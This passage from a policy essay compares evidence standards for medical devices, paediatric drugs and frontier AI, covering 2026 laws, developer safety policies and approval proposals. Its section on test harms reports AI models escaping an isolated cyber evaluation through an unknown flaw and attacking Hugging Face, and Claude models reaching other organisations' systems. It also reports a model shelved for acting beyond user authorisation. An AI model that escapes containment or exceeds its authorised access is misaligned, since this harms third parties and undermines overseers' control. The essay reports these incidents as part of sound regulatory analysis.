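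The stricter rules also apply to devices already on sale. Depending on a device's risk, its manufacturer may need a certificate from an independent organisation called a notified body. Very few of these organisations were ready when the rules took effect, which caused bottlenecks, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). A manufacturer could therefore have to stop selling a device while waiting for a certificate, even if it had the evidence and was willing to pay.

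Most figures on withdrawals come from organisations that want lighter rules. In April 2022 a task force of national regulators commissioned a survey from MedTech Europe (2022), the industry's trade association, which sent it to its members and encouraged other associations to invite theirs. Medtech Insight's *Extensive EU Medtech Regulatory Survey Reveals Scale Of MDR Hurdles* reported that, of more than 500,000 devices with certificates under the old rules, over 85% had none under the new ones. The deadline was still ahead, and many companies were waiting for certificates or had not yet applied, so this figure is not a withdrawal rate.

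Half of the companies also said they were giving the EU a lower priority for product launches. In the association's next survey, in spring 2024, the number of manufacturers choosing the EU for their first launch had fallen by 33% among large companies and 19% among small and medium-sized ones, according to Medical Device Network's *New report reveals ongoing industry challenges around EU's IVDR and MDR compliance*. These answers concern new devices, and a company that launches elsewhere first may still come to Europe later. The sample of 138 device makers was split fairly evenly between large and smaller companies (MedTech Europe, 2025), whereas around 90% of companies in the industry are small or medium-sized.

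Several German business associations have run their own surveys. DIHK, MedicalMountains and SPECTARIS's *Survey on the EU Medical Device Regulation* (2023) lists examples of discontinued products. Outsiders can check each example, but the list cannot show how common withdrawals are. BVMed, MedicalMountains, SPECTARIS and VDGH (2025) surveyed manufacturers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland and said their purpose was to gather evidence "in support of a revision proposal".

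Doctors have less to gain from lighter rules than manufacturers do. BioMed Alliance (2023), which represents medical societies, asked clinicians in 2022 whether devices they normally used had disappeared, and received 314 replies. Of these, 41% came from cardiology, and 49% of that group reported availability problems (Medical Xpress, 2022). That is only about 60 people, and clinicians who had lost a device had more reason to answer. The survey also found that devices were missing for various reasons, so the regulation can't account for all of them.

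Manufacturers' explanations for withdrawing products are weak evidence of their reasons, because no company would want to announce that it had dropped a device because it expected the device to fail. Medtech Insight's *MDR/IVDR Survey*, a report on a questionnaire that the publication itself called unscientific, quotes an executive at the diagnostics company Meridian Bioscience. She said before the rules took effect that the company would abandon some products "just because it's going to cost us more to keep it in Europe". She may well have been right about her company's products. Rzeczpospolita's *UE chce uprościć przepisy o wyrobach medycznych* reports a similar claim by the politician Andreas Glück, who told colleagues in the European Parliament that devices had often vanished because of bureaucracy rather than safety problems. His claim calls for the same caution.

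According to European Commission slides, there is a "significant difference" between the certification times that manufacturers report and those that notified bodies report. The best prospect for an independent count is *Study MD Availability*, led by Gesundheit Österreich, Austria's public health institute. The Commission funded the study from December 2022, and it was due to run until June 2026.

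### Later deadlines and lighter rules

The EU responded to the risk of shortages by giving companies more time. Existing devices that meet certain conditions can now stay on sale under their old certificates until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. The extensions have very likely helped to keep devices available, as MedTech Europe (2025) says, but this doesn't show why companies would otherwise have left the market. A company that expects its device to fail would welcome two more years of sales as much as one that needs time to finish a good study.

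Extensions can also discourage early testing under later rules. A company that paid for its evidence early has spent money that its competitors could keep, so next time it may wait to see whether the regulator extends the deadline.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed permanent changes, and Mondaq's *MDR/IVDR* describes the main ones. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, although notified bodies would still review devices periodically. Devices with a stable design and a long, safe history could rely on a lighter clinical evaluation. Manufacturers could also rely more on published studies, computer models and comparisons with similar devices. Olivér Várhelyi, the health commissioner, illustrated the need for change with the example of a screwdriver used with a pacemaker, which the rules can place in the same class as the pacemaker itself.

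Ending automatic expiry would mainly save money on repeated paperwork. The other changes also reduce how much new evidence a manufacturer must produce, so they could keep bad devices on the market as well as good ones. A history of safe use offers some protection against bad devices if someone recorded any failures, but the earlier rules often left those records incomplete.

The proposal was not yet law at the end of 2026. Agence Europe's *Medical devices, EU Member States support simplification of rules* reported that member states supported its aims but asked for clarifications. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reported that the full Parliament planned to vote between 14 and 17 December, before negotiations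 with the member states. The committee wants to halve assessment fees for the smallest companies when a device is for children or for a rare condition. This would lower the cost of keeping such devices on the market without weakening the evidence.

### Six extra months for testing a drug in children

American drug law offers companies a reward for testing medicines in children, whereas the pesticide and device rules relied on threats. Doctors had long given children medicines that companies had tested only in adults. Since 1997 the FDA has been able to send a company a written request for studies in children. If the company carries them out as requested, competitors must wait another six months before selling generic copies. The extension also covers the drug's adult uses, which usually bring in most of the revenue.

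The company earns the six months even if the drug doesn't work in children. This removes most of the reason to avoid a study that might go badly, though a safety problem in children could still hurt adult sales. A refusal is therefore easier to interpret than a missing pesticide dossier, because the company most likely expected the studies to cost more than the six months of sales were worth.

The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2007 that companies had agreed to 173 of 214 requests for studies of drugs still under patent. Nobody else had carried out the studies that companies declined. Sinha and colleagues (2018) examined 54 drugs that earned the extension between 2007 and 2012, after 141 trials. The studies for a typical drug cost its maker about $36 million, and the typical net return was about $176 million. Patients and insurers paid for this through six more months of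 high prices, which cost the public far more than funding the trials directly would have.

The size of the reward depends on a drug's sales, not on how much children need the evidence. If studies cost $36 million, a six-month extension of market protection brings in $150 million for a drug that earns $300 million a year, about four times the cost. For a drug that earns $40 million a year, the extension brings in only $20 million, so its maker will decline to run the studies. A drug whose patents have already expired usually gets no extension.

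Congress added a legal requirement in 2003, after a court had struck down the FDA's own attempt to require studies in children. A company that applies to sell a new drug, or an old one for a new use, must now generally study that use in children unless the FDA waives or postpones the requirement. The requirement doesn't prolong high prices for the public, but it covers only the use in the application, while a written request can cover any use that might help children.

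Many pesticides were withdrawn when regulators ordered new tests, but drug companies accepted such orders, probably because they had more to lose. A paediatric trial is a small part of the cost of a drug with a large adult market, and few companies would give up that market to avoid the trial. The owner of an old pesticide with modest sales had much less to protect. Neither the order nor the reward does much to get an old drug tested if it has low sales and no new application, and public funding is the obvious alternative for such drugs.

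### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The most useful records would link each withdrawal to the product's sales, the cost of the missing studies and any warning signs from before the review. Researchers could then compare products with similar sales but different safety records. If companies withdrew the ones with warning signs much more often, companies' private knowledge of their products would be a good explanation. Cost would be a better one if, among products with equally clean records, companies mainly withdrew those with low sales. Sales figures are usually confidential, which may be why the published reviews only count dossiers.

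Injury reports from other markets can help explain why a company withdrew a device. If a device disappears from Europe but stays on sale in the United States with few reported injuries, the company probably left Europe for some reason other than expecting the device to prove dangerous. The evidence is weaker if American doctors rarely use the device or nobody monitors it closely.

In 2008 the EU also let companies resubmit pesticide substances that had dropped out of its review. The later decisions give a pass rate for the resubmitted substances. That rate will be too high as an estimate for all the substances that dropped out, because companies were most likely to resubmit if they had promising evidence and good sales.

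A random sample would avoid this problem. Suppose a regulator paid for the missing studies of 50 of the 670 substances, chosen at random. If 40 passed, then between about two thirds and nine tenths of all 670 would probably have passed. If only 5 passed, the owners had mostly been right to withdraw their products. At the €4 million per dossier in the earlier example, the sample would cost €200 million, so a regulator might prefer to start by requiring companies to hand over any safety data they already hold when they withdraw a product. Those files would at least show what the companies knew at the time.

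## What AI developers did when evidence was expected of them

An AI developer that supplies no evidence can usually continue selling, whereas a pesticide maker that sent European regulators no dossier lost its market. As of December 2026, none of the main rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, requires an authority to approve the evidence before release. But developers do have legal duties to test and publish, and some have made stricter promises of their own.

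### The rules in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that could cause widespread harm to evaluate those models and run adversarial tests (organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse a model). They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft and attack. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), these duties began on 2 August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed.

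The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model itself, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A developer still doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model.

Three American states have passed laws that share much of their wording: California's SB 53 (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025)), New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) and Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put most of the duties on developers with annual revenue above $500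 million. Each requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. None of the three laws requires a particular test or a particular result. A developer could therefore run a weak test, report it honestly and release the model the same day, as long as its own framework didn't require a better one.

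The first version of New York's RAISE Act prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it required an annual independent audit. The amended law contains neither provision, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The prohibition would have come closest to an approval standard, although the developer would have been the first to judge whether its model met it.

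Illinois is the only one of the three that requires audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass the audit even if its model is dangerous.

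California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires anyone to hire one. An audit may, however, reduce a developer's legal liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Like the policy of granting six extra months of market protection for testing a drug in children, the laws reward developers for producing evidence rather than penalizing them for lacking it. Reduced liability is harder to value than extra market protection, because a developer doesn't know whether anyone will sue.

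In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. But the accord doesn't set a common testing method or appoint a common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Congress has not passed any of the bills that would require evaluations before release.

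| Rule | Applies from | Tests or audits | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Evaluations and adversarial tests | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | None prescribed | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | None prescribed | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
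| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Annual independent audit of compliance | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | External auditor or evaluator | None |

From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners and its offices in the state, so filing it is more like registering a company than winning approval for a drug.

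### When the applicant sets the standard

In the models of approval, the regulator chooses the standard and the applicant decides whether to try to meet it. Under the state laws, the developer does both. New York can fine a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework, but a developer that changes its framework only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that expects to miss its standard therefore has a reason to lower it first, and a new developer has a reason to promise little.

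The fines add only a little to this incentive. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine equals less than half an hour of revenue. The largest European fine would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue, which would pay for a great deal of testing.

Low standards are less of a problem if a law is meant to collect information. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks to inform future policies. AI changes so quickly that a government could easily lock in the wrong rule if it acted early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if it waited. A law with no pass mark gives developers little reason to abandon a model, so they continue to report. The state learns something about every released model but may not learn enough about the dangerous ones.

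AI developers also have a better alternative to release than drug companies do. A drug that never reaches the market earns nothing, while a developer can use an unreleased model for its own programming and research. In Stephenson's terms, the developer has a higher default payoff, so it has less to gain from producing the evidence required for release. The three states partly account for this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries.

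The evidence so far on how developers respond consists of single cases with no comparison group, so nobody knows what the same company would have done under a looser or stricter rule. The companies also set most of the standards in these cases themselves.

### Conceding that a model may be dangerous

A drug company has to show that its product works, but the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic let the developer release a model without the equivalent proof. If tests can't show that the model is below a certain level of danger, the developer can assume that it has reached that level and release it with the safeguards the policy prescribes.

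In May 2025, Anthropic applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Its policy sorted models into safety levels, and ASL-3 required stronger protection against theft of the model and against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not determined that the model needed these safeguards, but could no longer clearly rule out the danger, as it had for earlier models.

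OpenAI did the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as "High" risk in biology and chemistry. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) acknowledged that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, the threshold for that category. In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as "High" risk in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

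These cases mostly show a standard working as intended. The policies required safeguards when the danger was uncertain, and the companies applied those safeguards. Both companies had tested their models before conceding that the danger was uncertain, so the standard had not deterred testing altogether.

It may still have reduced the amount of testing. Suppose the safeguards for a model cost $5 million, and a further study has a 30% chance of showing that the model doesn't need them. The study would save the developer $1.5 million on average, so a developer that cares only about its costs will not pay more than that for it. If the study isn't done, the public loses little as long as the safeguards work well, but if they are weak, it would have been useful to know how dangerous the model was.

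A concession is also attractive only because the developer can still release the model. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said a company that describes its system as very dangerous should not put it on the market. She added that such statements could be part of a company's marketing.

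If regulators followed that principle, conceding would become far more expensive. With a release worth $500 million at stake, the study in the example would be worth up to $150 million to the developer. The developer would have a strong reason to test more, but also to choose tests that are likely to make the model look harmless and to stop describing its models as possibly dangerous. Developers probably found it easier to classify their models honestly in 2025 and 2026 because doing so didn't prevent a release.

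### Weakening the promise to pause

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened this promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on publishing plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and assessments, called Risk Reports.

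Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may be no safer. For example, suppose four developers each account for a quarter of the danger. If one pauses, the danger falls by at most a quarter, and by less if its customers move to the other three. The developer that pauses is the only one set back, and it can no longer do safety research on the newest models.

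Critics saw the change as the loss of the policy's most important commitment, and the newsletter Transformer covered it under the title *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Under the new condition, if several developers are close together and all follow the same rule, none has a significant lead, so none pauses, however dangerous their models are. The promise is therefore weakest when competition is most intense, which is also when companies are most tempted to take risks.

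Henry and Ottaviani's case for a moderate standard gives Anthropic's position some support, since a weaker promise that a company keeps is worth more than a stronger one it breaks under pressure. But the regulator in their model has no stake in the applicant's profits. Anthropic wrote the standard and was also the applicant, so it had a commercial interest in the change.

The revision is not a case of deterred testing, since Anthropic continued to test its models and promised to publish more about them. It doesn't show a standard working as intended either, because the company relaxed the standard instead of meeting it. It does show that a voluntary standard can change when it becomes expensive, which a legal standard does less easily. (New York's prohibition on unreasonably risky releases disappeared before it ever took effect, so legal standards aren't immune.)

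### When existing tests cannot answer the question

Developers may also fail to supply stronger evidence because no suitable test exists. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", so the true figure might be slightly or several times higher.

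This kind of measurement needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. If the model completes almost everything, the results show that it is capable but not how capable. Adding a few longer tasks would help only a little. A model that completed 4 of 5 such tasks could have a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%, using a 95% confidence interval. If it completed 80 of 100, the range would narrow to 71% to 87%.

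Longer tasks take a lot of work to prepare, because a skilled person normally has to complete each one to establish how long it takes. Completing 100 tasks of 40 hours each takes 4,000 hours of expert work, or about two years for one person, before the model attempts anything. Several people could share the work, but models may improve in the meantime and complete the new tasks too.

The limit on what METR's tests can measure differs both from a deterred test, where the developer decides that the evidence is too expensive, and from a working standard, where the regulator learns something that justifies a refusal. But the limit does affect what a standard can achieve. Suppose a rule allowed the release of a model only if METR's tests showed that its time horizon was below 24 hours. A model with a true horizon of 20 hours would be under the threshold, but its developer couldn't prove it. The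 rule would block models on either side of the threshold, so no developer would have a reason to pay for the test.

This problem is probably worse for AI than for drugs. A company that needs stronger evidence about a drug can usually enrol more patients in the same kind of trial, which measures the same thing however well the drug works. A test of AI capabilities can become useless within months because newer models are too capable for it to measure. A developer might therefore prefer to concede that a model may be dangerous, partly because conceding doesn't require a test that nobody has built.

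### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In the company's own tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised. An AI agent with this fault might change files or enter systems that nobody had asked it to touch.

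OpenAI ran the tests, got bad results, and withheld the model although no authority had ordered it to, probably at a large commercial cost. It acted like a drug company that drops a product after a bad trial. Of these cases, this is the clearest example of a standard working as intended.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the model isn't clear evidence that a stricter standard makes developers give up earlier, because nobody outside the company knows at what point it would have shelved the model under a looser one. The decision may not have depended on a fixed standard. OpenAI was already under pressure after its agents attacked another company during a test in July, and another incident would have damaged its reputation and its relations with governments.

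The word "abandonment" may also be too strong. A drug company that drops a product usually stops spending money on it, while OpenAI could retrain the model, release it later or use parts of the work in a successor. OpenAI could also keep using the model internally, and a fault that made it unsafe for customers could then still cause harm inside the company or, if the model got out of a test environment, to others.

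The public learned about this model because OpenAI had planned to release it and a newspaper found out that the plan had changed. Outsiders usually don't hear about models that developers drop before announcing them, just as they usually don't hear about drugs that never enter a trial, so they can't tell what share of models developers shelve.

### When the tests themselves cause harm

The attack in July happened during an evaluation of how well OpenAI's models could exploit security flaws. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes how they found a previously unknown flaw in one of its components, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions taken in the attack.

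Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs. It found three cases in which its Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems because a setup mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. That is only about one case in 47,000 runs, but a developer that runs this many evaluations should expect such accidents unless it improves its containment.

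Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models in July and later resumed them. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also reported that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The halt temporarily reduced the evidence available about the models' hacking ability. Anthropic stopped the tests because they had become a danger to other people, so this is not an example of an approval standard deterring testing.

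Better containment costs money, which could lead to less testing in future, because in the models applicants quit sooner when testing costs more. The most informative cyber tests are also likely to be the most dangerous, because they give the AI realistic tools and targets. So a developer might prefer a safer but less informative test.

Testing could also carry legal risk. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, though not tests under real-world conditions. Experts mostly think the Act doesn't apply to the incidents of 2026, according to Hardwareluxx, but a Commission official argued that it could apply if a model escaped from a test and the escape affected the EU market.

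If the official is right, a developer could face a fine over a test of an unreleased model. This would encourage developers to contain their tests properly, but it could also discourage them from running the tests or from reviewing old runs as thoroughly as Anthropic did. A regulator could reduce the risk of less thorough reviews by treating an accident more leniently if the developer looks for it and reports it promptly.

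### Late answers and missing products in Europe

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to AI developers in late August 2026. One set concerned safety, including independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients and that the Commission had found the information they volunteered about the summer's incidents inadequate. If a developer's answers are insufficient, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

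The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Commission. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes both sets. The duty to publish these summaries began a year before the Commission could enforce it, and many companies seem to have waited during that year. Some may have had good reason, because models already on sale have a longer deadline.

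This delay is not a case of deterred testing either, because a summary of training data requires no experiment and the companies already have the information. They may have been protecting trade secrets or avoiding copyright claims, and their models stayed on sale in the meantime. The European pesticide review would have removed a product whose owner delayed like this. When a company can keep its product on the market without supplying the evidence, a stricter requirement is more likely to make it withhold the evidence than withdraw the product.

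Several well-known products were released late in Europe or not at all, but mostly because of other laws. In June 2023, Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's privacy regulator said it had not seen the company's data protection assessment, Politico reported. Bard became available in the EU a month later. The regulator had asked for evidence that Google could supply fairly quickly, so the standard seems to have worked as intended, with a short delay.

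Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, from European iPhones. It blamed a competition law that requires its products to work with other companies' products. It released the features in the EU in 2025. The dispute was about giving rivals access, and no regulator had asked for tests that Apple was unwilling to run, so the delay is not an example of an evidence standard or of deterred testing.

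Meta's decision comes closer to deterrence. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal model, which can process images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment there. Axios reported that Meta's main concern was not the AI Act but whether privacy law allowed it to train models on Europeans' data. The kind of uncertainty Stern found among makers of new medical devices may therefore have kept the model out of the EU. But Meta was also campaigning for lighter European rules and had an interest in showing the drawbacks of the existing ones. It had already built the model and was releasing it elsewhere, so there is no clear sign that it tested the model less, even though the EU lost access to it.

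## How demanding AI deployment evidence should be: models and proposals

Developers of frontier AI mostly set their own safety standards. Several researchers, and one of the largest developers, want governments to demand more. Their proposals range from a duty to keep records to a licence for each training run. Such rules could lead a developer to test more, test less or give up on a model.

### Approval before release

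Daniel Carpenter, who built the model of drug approval with Ting, later asked with Carson Ezell whether the same kind of regulation would suit frontier AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they argue that a regulator usually wants more proof before a release than the developer would ask of itself, which gives developers a reason to test more. They also see obstacles, one of which is that the number of firms to regulate could be "so large as to defy manageability".

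In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) draws on their work to propose a detailed plan based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before using more than about 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. The regulator would check the results before allowing the release and could recall the model later.

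Salvador thinks testing might increase even under a weak approval gate, where the regulator decides from the developer's own records and assumes they are true. The developer might test more because a fuller record could make approval faster or more certain. Salvador presents this as an idea for others to study and has no data on it.

The main weakness of such a gate is that the developer chooses which tests to run and which results to submit. It could run many tests its model is sure to pass, and the regulator would learn very little. Spot checks would discourage false records. If the regulator rechecked one record in 20, a penalty of about $200 million would deter a developer that stood to gain $10 million from a false one. But spot checks would not reveal which tests the developer had avoided.

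A different weakness of Carpenter and Ezell's argument is that a demanding regulator gets more testing only from developers that still find it worthwhile to apply. Suppose an AI model has a prior probability of 0.9 of being safe, the approval standard is 0.99 and a test costs 20. In the one-shot model, the highest possible chance of approval is the prior divided by the standard, or about 91%. A developer that values approval at 100 can expect up to about 91 from testing, which is more than the test costs, so it tests. A developer that values approval at 20 can expect at most about 18, so it doesn't test, although its AI model is just as likely to be safe.

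The second developer gives up because the test is too expensive, and the level of the standard matters very little. At a standard of 0.95, its expected benefit from testing would be 19, still less than the test costs. Any developer that valued approval at more than about 22 would test even if the regulator demanded certainty. When most models are probably safe, a regulator can therefore demand near-certainty and lose few applicants, provided that showing near-certainty costs no more than producing weaker evidence.

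Salvador cites aviation as a success, with two deaths in American commercial flying since 2010. That figure leaves out the deaths in the 737 MAX crashes abroad.

### How many trials near-certainty takes

Showing that an AI model almost never fails can take far more testing than showing that it rarely fails. Suppose a regulator wants to know that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the regulator needs this chance to be at most 5%, which takes about 3/p trials, all without a failure. A limit of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials, and a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million.

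If each trial costs $10, testing the first limit costs $30,000 and testing the second costs $30 million. Hardly any frontier developer would abandon a model over $30,000, but a $30 million test would stop every developer that expected to earn less than that from the release. It would also stop some that expected to earn more, because the model might fail the test.

Short records of success are weak evidence for the same reason. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that these successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Nine successes show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 28%.

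A test that allows no failures also rejects many good models. A model ten times safer than the limit would still fail at least once in 3/p trials about 26% of the time. Allowing up to two failures in 6.3/p trials would give the regulator the same 95% confidence, and this model would pass 97% of the time. So a regulator that wants to reject fewer good models may have to require about twice as much testing, which some developers won't be able to afford.

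These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of one request give the regulator much less evidence than 3,000 different requests, and people who want to misuse a model will look for requests that nobody tested. A low failure rate may still be too high. A model that answers 100 million requests a day and fails once in a million will fail 100 times a day. If a single failure could be catastrophic, the developer needs evidence beyond trial counts, for instance that the model lacks the knowledge needed to cause the harm.

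### Asking for records first

Other researchers doubt that governments know enough to set a pass mark. A group of 17 led by Rishi Bommasani argued in 2024 that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence about risks before committing to strong measures. Casper and colleagues reply that developers hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Setting a high standard of proof for regulators can therefore mean that nobody collects the evidence, just as setting too high a standard for applicants can.

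Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules now. Their 15 goals include registration of frontier models, risk assessments by both developers and outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

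They expect these rules to change what companies write down. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to record dangers, because an opponent can use the records in court. If the law requires the records and outsiders can examine them, a company can no longer protect itself by not keeping them.

However, a developer that must disclose everything it finds has a reason to avoid optional studies. Suppose such a study costs 1 and has a 20% chance of revealing a danger whose disclosure would cost the developer 50 in lawsuits and lost sales. The study's expected cost is then 11, so the developer will skip it unless the knowledge is worth at least that much. One item on Casper and colleagues' list would partly remedy this by letting courts compare a developer's records with those of its competitors. This would put pressure on a developer that had looked less carefully than its competitors, but only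 if some of them had looked carefully.

They answer the complaint about cost by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do the most burdensome items. This is a good answer for the largest developers but a weaker one for the rest. Process rules, like the American state laws, have no pass mark, so they give developers little reason to drop a model but also don't stop a dangerous release.

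### Safety cases during training

In September 2026, OpenAI called for developers to present safety cases before continuing frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. This would move the decision from release to development, when a company can still change its plans and an approval rule for releases would not yet apply.

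An early safety case depends heavily on predictions, because the most informative tests need the finished model. A high standard set before the model is finished might be impossible for any honest developer to meet, but if the regulator accepted predictions without checking them, developers would learn to write persuasive documents.

Part of Salvador's plan could make such predictions easier to check. Before training, the developer would estimate what its model could do at several checkpoints, and the developer or the regulator would then test the model at each one. Accurate estimates at the first three checkpoints would give some reason to trust the estimate for the fourth. If the model turned out to be much more capable than expected, the developer would have to explain why before continuing. Salvador acknowledges that nobody has established how reliable the method is.

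### Which company has to meet the requirement

Often one company builds a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak safety requirement on the second company alone can make the final product less safe.

In the game, the regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree on how to share the revenue. Next, the creator chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist can make it safer. Either company can withdraw. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table shows this version for two companies that share revenue equally.

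| Minimum safety required | Creator's level | Final level | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 from the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 from the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 from the creator | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 from the creator and 1 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

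Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 in safety. If the creator added nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the creator would lose revenue. Under a requirement of 0.49, if the creator adds nothing, the specialist must reach 0.49 by itself or abandon the product. Reaching 0.49 alone still leaves the specialist a small profit, so the creator spends nothing on safety and earns more than before.

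Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak requirement on the specialist reduces safety whenever the two companies share revenue and costs rise in this way. A requirement at or above the unregulated level, here 0.50, never reduces safety. With equal shares, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.50 does.

Regulating both companies can leave both better off. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and so does revenue, which more than pays for the extra work. The companies couldn't reach this result through an informal promise. Once the creator had invested 0.50, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by going on to 1, and the creator would end up worse off than without the promise. The law makes the promise binding, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation. But if the law required a final level above 2, the work would cost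 more than the product could earn, and nobody would build it.

The game has no testing, because everyone in it can see how safe the product is. But if only the specialist had to prove that a product was safe, the creator would probably be tempted to leave the testing to the specialist as well, even though the specialist knows less about the model and may not have full access to it.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a similar market and finds no backfiring. In Tsoy's model, one creator serves several competing specialists. The specialists pay for accidents, so they want a safe model, and the creator can charge them more for one. A requirement on the specialists increases investment in safety if it is above the level they would choose anyway, and changes nothing if it is below. Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues using a simple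 cost function and not modelling competition and bargaining directly.

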